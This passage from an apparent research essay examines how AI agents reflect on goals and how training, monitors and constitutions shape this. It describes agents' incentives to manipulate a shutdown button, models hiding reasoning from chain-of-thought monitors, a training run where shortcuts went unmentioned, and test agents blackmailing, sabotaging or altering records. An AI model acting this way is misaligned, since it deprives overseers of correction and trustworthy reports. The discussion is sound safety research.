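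Thornley's aim is narrower than that of Soares and colleagues. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button and doesn't try to prevent or cause the press. This aim doesn't cover honesty or repairing the button, but even so, it is hard to achieve with ordinary preferences. *The Law of Stop* describes theorems showing that useful qualities, such as patience and the ability to tell better options from worse ones, can strengthen an agent's incentive to manipulate the button. A patient agent, for example, has more to gain from running longer.

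Hudson objects that Thornley's design can make an agent perform worse and doesn't fully ensure corrigibility, because the agent acts as if it were certain to survive a shutdown command even when the chance is very small. When it compares longer futures, it considers only those in which it is still running, so it could put effort into plans that will almost never matter.

Reflection might also lead the agent to fill the gap in its preferences. A gap is less obviously a fault than the cycle that cost the woman swapping holidays $30, so the agent may have no strong reason to remove it. But if the agent came to prefer five hours with ten coins to three hours with two, it would again have something to gain by staying on.

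## How could an agent be trained to reflect the right amount?

Developers can already train language models to stop thinking about a sum or a program at roughly the right time, by checking the answer or testing the program. When a model thinks about its goals, developers often have nothing to check its conclusion against.

### Learning when to stop

De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned the value of computation into a reward for training. In simplified notation, a piece of written reasoning earns

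ln(p_after / p_before) − 0.1 × ln(length),

where p_before is the probability the model gives to the correct answer without the reasoning, p_after is the probability with it, and length is the number of tokens. Suppose 100 tokens of reasoning raise the probability from 20% to 80%. The reward is 1.39 − 0.46 = 0.93. If 200 tokens raised it to 85%, they would earn only 0.92, so the model should learn to prefer the shorter reasoning.

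The model wrote four pieces of reasoning for each question, and the researchers trained it on the one with the highest reward. On three small models of the time, this cut the length of the reasoning by 36–37% compared with ordinary prompting, without lowering accuracy. But the models already wrote less on easy questions before training, partly because the sample solutions in their prompts were shorter for easy questions. The reduction is therefore only weak evidence that the models learned to judge which questions need thought.

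An agent that works in many steps needs a different measure, because careful thought now may prevent a mistake much later. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PORA*, had an agent finish the same task twice from the same point, once with a short limit on its next piece of reasoning and once with a long one. The difference in results is an estimate of what the extra thought achieved. A small program learns to predict this difference and weighs it against how much of the thinking budget later steps will need.

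These are the success rates on three tests in which the agent had to use a memory store:

| Type of memory | Best rival method | Always short | Always long | PORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value | 44.5% | 74.2% | 73.5% | 77.4% |
| Vector | 49.7% | 71.0% | 74.8% | 81.3% |
| Recursive summary | 63.9% | 79.4% | 83.9% | 81.3% |

PORA beat the best rival by 17 to 33 percentage points, but most of that lead came from the rest of the agent's design. The same agent was well ahead of the rivals even when it always thought briefly. Compared with the better fixed amount of thinking, choosing when to think added 3 points on one test and 6.5 on another, but lost 2.6 on the third. It saved computation more clearly on other tasks. On programming problems, PORA did about as well as an agent that always thought for longer, while using 50.6% fewer tokens. On mathematics, it did about as well with 31.2%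 fewer requests to the model.

*MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate small model, the controller, to monitor another model's reasoning. At the end of a paragraph, the controller can let the reasoning continue, prompt the model to take shorter steps or skip ahead, or end the reasoning. Only correct answers earn a bonus for brevity, and wrong answers get the same penalty whatever their length, so the controller gains nothing by ending the reasoning early on a hard problem if the answer is wrong. If three correct solutions take 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, the first earns the full bonus, the second earns half and the third earns none.

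With this controller, a 7-billion-parameter model became 4.7 points more accurate and wrote 53.3% less. A model that was not used to train the controller became 2.9 points more accurate and wrote 50.3% less. On a larger model, the reasoning became 46% shorter but accuracy stayed about the same.

An agent can sometimes control its deliberation well without being trained to. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's Meta-Reasoning Agent, in which a controller directs other models. The controller records what they have found, lists what they could do next, weighs each option against the remaining budget, and assigns the work. On a test of rebuilding computer programs, the agent scored 71.5% with GPT-5.5. A version that made each of these decisions in a single step scored 63.7%, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, scored 58.0%.

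The controller's own thinking uses part of the same budget, so it can lower the score when the budget is small, as the archivist's analysis did when it took 11 minutes. The result is good evidence that planning one's thinking helps on long tasks. But the controller follows prompts on how to weigh its options, so the result doesn't show that a model has learned to judge how useful more thinking would be.

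### When doubt is a poor guide

*Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that training an agent to think more whenever it is unsure can backfire. The study measured how unsure models were about their next words, then compared the results of acting at once and of first trying out possible actions. With one small model, Qwen3, greater uncertainty predicted more benefit from extra computation on programming tasks, but less benefit on questions that required searching for evidence.

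The pattern could also reverse between models on the same task. On a fact-checking test, the correlation between doubt and benefit was −0.156 for Phi-3.5 and +0.428 for Llama 3.1. In settings where doubt was a strong signal, a rule based on the wrong direction of correlation cut the success rate by 23 to 37 points, leaving the agent worse off than with no extra computation.

Li and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two reasons for doubt. A programmer may be unsure because there are several workable ways to write a function, and can try them out and keep the best. A fact-checker may be unsure because they haven't found the relevant document, and thinking harder will only produce more guesses. Whether doubt predicts a benefit from more thinking overall depends on which reason is more common, which depends on what the model already knows.

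The same distinction applies to goals. If two parts of a traveller's request conflict, an assistant may be able to work out a reading that fits both. If the traveller hasn't mentioned a budget, the assistant should ask. Someone wondering whether to become a parent may be unsure for both reasons, and more thought will help only with the part that doesn't depend on an experience they haven't had.

### The missing answer key

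All the trained methods above rely on a score for the finished task. De Sabbata and colleagues used known answers, and Yan and colleagues used each task's own evaluator. An assigned goal can be checked in a similar way, because the person who set it can say what they meant, but there is no correct answer to check a revised final goal against.

The lawyer's case shows what happens if a trainer makes up a correct answer. Suppose reflection lowers her probability of choosing a partnership from 70% to 40% and raises her probability of choosing shorter hours from 30% to 60%. Under De Sabbata and colleagues' formula, ignoring length, the reward for her reflection is ln(0.4/0.7) = −0.56 if the trainer treats the partnership as correct and ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.69 if the trainer treats shorter hours as correct. The trainer would therefore penalize or reward the same reflection depending on which goal they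 preferred from the start. An agent would learn not to reflect if the trainer used its old goal as the correct answer, and would learn to change its mind if the trainer used whatever goal it ended up with.

*Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial workaround for this. Its program uses a model's internal activity to predict whether the current answer is right, whether the final answer will be right, whether a right answer will appear along the way, and whether the final answer will match the current one. Using these predictions to decide when to stop the model saved 41% of tokens on one small model and 51% on another, with no loss of accuracy.

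Only the prediction of whether the current answer will match the final one can be trained without an answer key, because researchers just need to record where the reasoning ended up. They could train an agent in the same way to predict whether more reflection would change its goal, and to stop reflecting when it predicts no change. The agent would avoid a lot of thinking that makes no difference, but it still couldn't tell whether a change would be an improvement.

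### Signals that could replace the key

The principal's later judgment is the most obvious substitute. A trainer could use Yan and colleagues' method and run the same request twice, having the assistant act immediately in one run and first consider what the traveller meant in the other. The traveller would then judge the two trips without knowing which was which. From these judgments, the assistant would learn which kinds of request benefit from reflection.

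Verdicts become less reliable when the agent can influence them. If the assistant sends donations meant for a hospital to a water project and then argues persuasively for clean water, the charity may approve because of the argument. Training on that approval would reward persuasion. A trainer could ask someone at the charity who hasn't read the argument, or ask the charity again a year later. Neither would help much with a mistake that nobody can reverse.

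Agreement between separate reflections is another possible training signal. If five independent reflections each have a 70% chance of being right, a majority of them will be right 84% of the time. But five copies of one model share the same training, so they may all make the same mistake. If agreement is rewarded, a model could also learn to always conclude that its present goal is fine. It would probably be better to treat disagreement as a warning than to reward agreement. When the copies disagree, the agent can put off anything irreversible and consult its principal.

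A trainer could also reward well-timed questions. In the earlier flight example, a correct answer was worth 4.2 on average, so a question with a penalty of 2 is worth asking. Training on many simulated travellers should teach the assistant to ask it, even though about three in ten want an easy journey and the assistant would have booked them the right flight without asking. The simulation must also make some bookings final. Otherwise the assistant could book first and correct its mistake later, and would have no reason to learn when to ask.

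No one can answer a question about an agent's final goal in this way. But a trainer can reward the agent for telling its principal that it has come to doubt a goal before it acts on that doubt. The trainer only has to judge whether the agent spoke up in time.

### Teaching the reasons behind principles

Developers can also try to influence what a model concludes when it reflects. One approach is to teach it why its principles make sense, so that it finds good reasons for them if it examines them. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, which Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, describe as a 20,000-word account of Claude's values, character and ethical framework. It also covers more specific guidelines on matters such as medical advice. Anthropic wants Claude to follow these, but also to recognise that their deeper purpose is to help it behave safely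 and ethically.

OpenAI moved in a similar direction when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. It argued in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) that models need to understand human intentions and values to judge well in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the new version's five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. According to *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version and that it was exploring training methods to help them internalise the principles.

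To teach a model a reason, training examples must include cases where that reason changes the answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have answers that several principles support equally well, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. This matters for reflection because a model could get every easy example right while holding quite different views about why the answers are right.

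Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, provide the best evidence for teaching reasons. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. They then trained copies of it on different material:

| Training material | Approximate tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
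| None | – | 22% |
| Claude declines to misbehave in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with Claude explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Claude advises users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The advice conversations are the most impressive because they differ most from the test. In them, Claude only discusses a dilemma that a user faces, whereas in the test it has to act. Claude drafted each answer in these conversations, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

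Training directly on situations like those in the test generalised less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received this training and almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories described a character's thoughts as well as its actions. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a smaller model on documents about the constitution, and the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

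These results provide little evidence about how much a model should reflect. Kutasov and colleagues switched off the models' private reasoning when they made the conversations, so "reasons" here means the explanations that users see. They also didn't ask the trained models to reconsider their principles at length. After training on the documents, models answered somewhat differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. A model that had learned the constitution as facts about someone else might drop it on reflection.

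Understanding the reasons for a rule also makes it easier to reinterpret the rule. A model that knows its developers want it to seek approval because this prevents harm may decide it needn't ask when it is sure an act is harmless. The nurse who replaced her rules with a concern for well-being reasoned the same way. Teaching reasons therefore seems safer if the model also learns why its own certainty is not enough.

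Frontier models still misbehave in some realistic tests. A 2026 follow-up published by Anthropic describes simulated deployments in which agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a human proxy.

### Training an agent to leave its top goals alone

Developers could instead train a model not to examine its top goals at all, an option Herd considers in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*. Ordinary training on long tasks already discourages a model from changing its goal halfway through, because it would then fail the task. But Herd points out that this pressure weakens once the model has almost stopped questioning its goals in training, because there is little left to penalise. The habit of not questioning them may therefore be only just strong enough for the situations that training covered.

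Suppose a model questions its top goal once in 100,000 tasks. If its developers train it on 10,000 tasks, they have about a 10% chance of seeing this happen. If people then use the model for a million tasks, it will happen about ten times. One such case could have lasting effects if the model remembers its conclusion.

Developers could penalise reflection on top goals more deliberately and in many more situations. Herd thinks this might work for a while, but expects it to fail eventually for several reasons:

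- It is difficult to discourage thoughts about top goals without also discouraging useful thought about subgoals and requests.
- A model that can understand people's minds and debug complicated programs can probably notice a gap in its thinking about itself.
- Companies in a race have little short-term reason to do such training thoroughly.

Herd compares the plan to a dike that is bound to burst, though he hopes this intuition is wrong. Even if the plan worked, a model that never examined its top goals couldn't discover, as the man with the robot puppy did, that one of them rested on a false belief. It also couldn't notice that its training had gone wrong and tell its developers.

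A monitor could read the model's written reasoning and interrupt when the model starts deliberating about its top goals. Herd suggests having another model periodically summarise what the agent is thinking about and judge whether that is a good use of resources. But an agent that knew about the monitor would have a reason to write justifications that looked safe and do its other reasoning where the monitor couldn't read it.

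Training can produce this kind of concealment by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the drop in open discussion made the model look better behaved than it was. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

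That was a single training run about shortcuts, so it is only indirect evidence about goals. Still, a penalty on reflection would work in much the same way. A model penalized for writing "I wonder why I follow users' requests" could avoid the penalty by no longer reflecting on the question, or by no longer writing its reflections down. Developers who saw the sentence disappear would not know which had happened, and they would have lost their best chance to see where the reflection was leading.

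Even a neutral penalty on length might have some of this effect. De Sabbata and colleagues' formula penalizes every token regardless of its content, and remarks about goals will seldom help a model solve a math problem. Training could therefore remove such remarks from the written reasoning even though nobody intended to hide them. Wen and colleagues' controller seems safer in this respect because it can end another model's reasoning without changing that model's training, so the model cannot learn to hide anything from it.

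### Provoking reflection and correcting the results

If a model is likely to examine its goals sooner or later, developers could have it do so during training, while they can still correct it. Herd suggests that a second model could ask leading questions, raise ethical paradoxes or argue against the first model's goals. Herd tried something similar by hand in one long conversation with Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. Claude could follow all the main arguments in Herd's essay and produce many of them itself, but it needed a lot of prompting to explore them in depth. It also expressed interest in preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals.

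Herd mainly discusses provoking such thoughts to make them rarer, which has the same problems as any other penalty on reflection. The trainer might do better to let the model reflect freely and correct only what it does next. Suppose a model concludes that being harmless means forcing people to be safe. The trainer could put it in a simulation where it has the power to do this, and reward it for explaining its concern to people and leaving the decision to them, without scoring its written reasoning.

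A trainer can use this approach without knowing the best final goal. They only need to recognise bad conclusions, such as forcing people to be safe, just as Carlsmith could rule out eating bricks without deciding which version of himself had the most authority. But some bad conclusions may look harmless until the model has much more power.

Another difficulty is that the corrections have to generalise, because no one can provoke every line of reasoning a capable model might follow. In Kutasov and colleagues' advice conversations, rewriting answers to other people's dilemmas changed how Claude acted in dilemmas of its own, which gives some reason for hope. But nobody has shown that the same happens when a model corrects its conclusions about its own goals.

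A model might also learn which conclusions its trainers accept and act on them only while it thinks it is in training. Scoring actions instead of thoughts doesn't prevent this, but it gives the model less reason to disguise its reasoning.

### Measuring whether the training worked

An experiment could compare these approaches using four copies of one current model. Researchers would teach the first copy the reasons for its principles, train the second to avoid examining its top goals, provoke and correct reflection in the third, and give the fourth the same amount of unrelated training. They would then measure how often each copy reflects and what it does afterwards.

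The researchers should choose at random when to make a copy reflect. If they did so only when it seemed unsure, they would build in the assumption that Li and colleagues found unreliable. At each chosen point, they could continue one run without reflection and another with it, as Yan and colleagues did. For assigned goals, the principal could judge the two results. For final goals, the researchers could record whether the copy told anyone about a change of goal, whether it then let them reverse the change, and whether it behaved well in situations far from its training.

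Researchers also need to count only the reflection that finishes in time to affect the agent's action. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) studied simulated laboratory decisions in which a late answer has no effect because the system has already taken a default action. In their example, answers improve on the default by 0.2 on average and half arrive in time, so the benefit appears to be 0.1. But if the model is slowest on the cases where it helps most, the answers that arrive in time may gain only 0.05, which makes the real benefit 0.025. An agent could also reach excellent conclusions about its goals just after making a choice it can't undo, so researchers should score the action it takes.

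Trainers could check whether the copies are hiding their reflection by comparing their actions with their written reasoning. Suppose copies trained to avoid reflection write about their goals 60% less than before, but still change what they pursue just as often. The training has either hidden the reflection or replaced it with drift, where goals change without reflection. If the copies also change what they pursue less often, the training has probably worked, at least in the situations tested.

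Rare changes will be the hardest to measure. If a model keeps its goal through 3,000 ordinary tasks, researchers can be about 95% confident that the chance of a change is below 0.1% per task. But in the earlier example, a 0.1% chance was enough to make a lasting change likely within a thousand tasks. Researchers would therefore learn more if they also used a second model to provoke reflection, rather than only waiting for it to happen.
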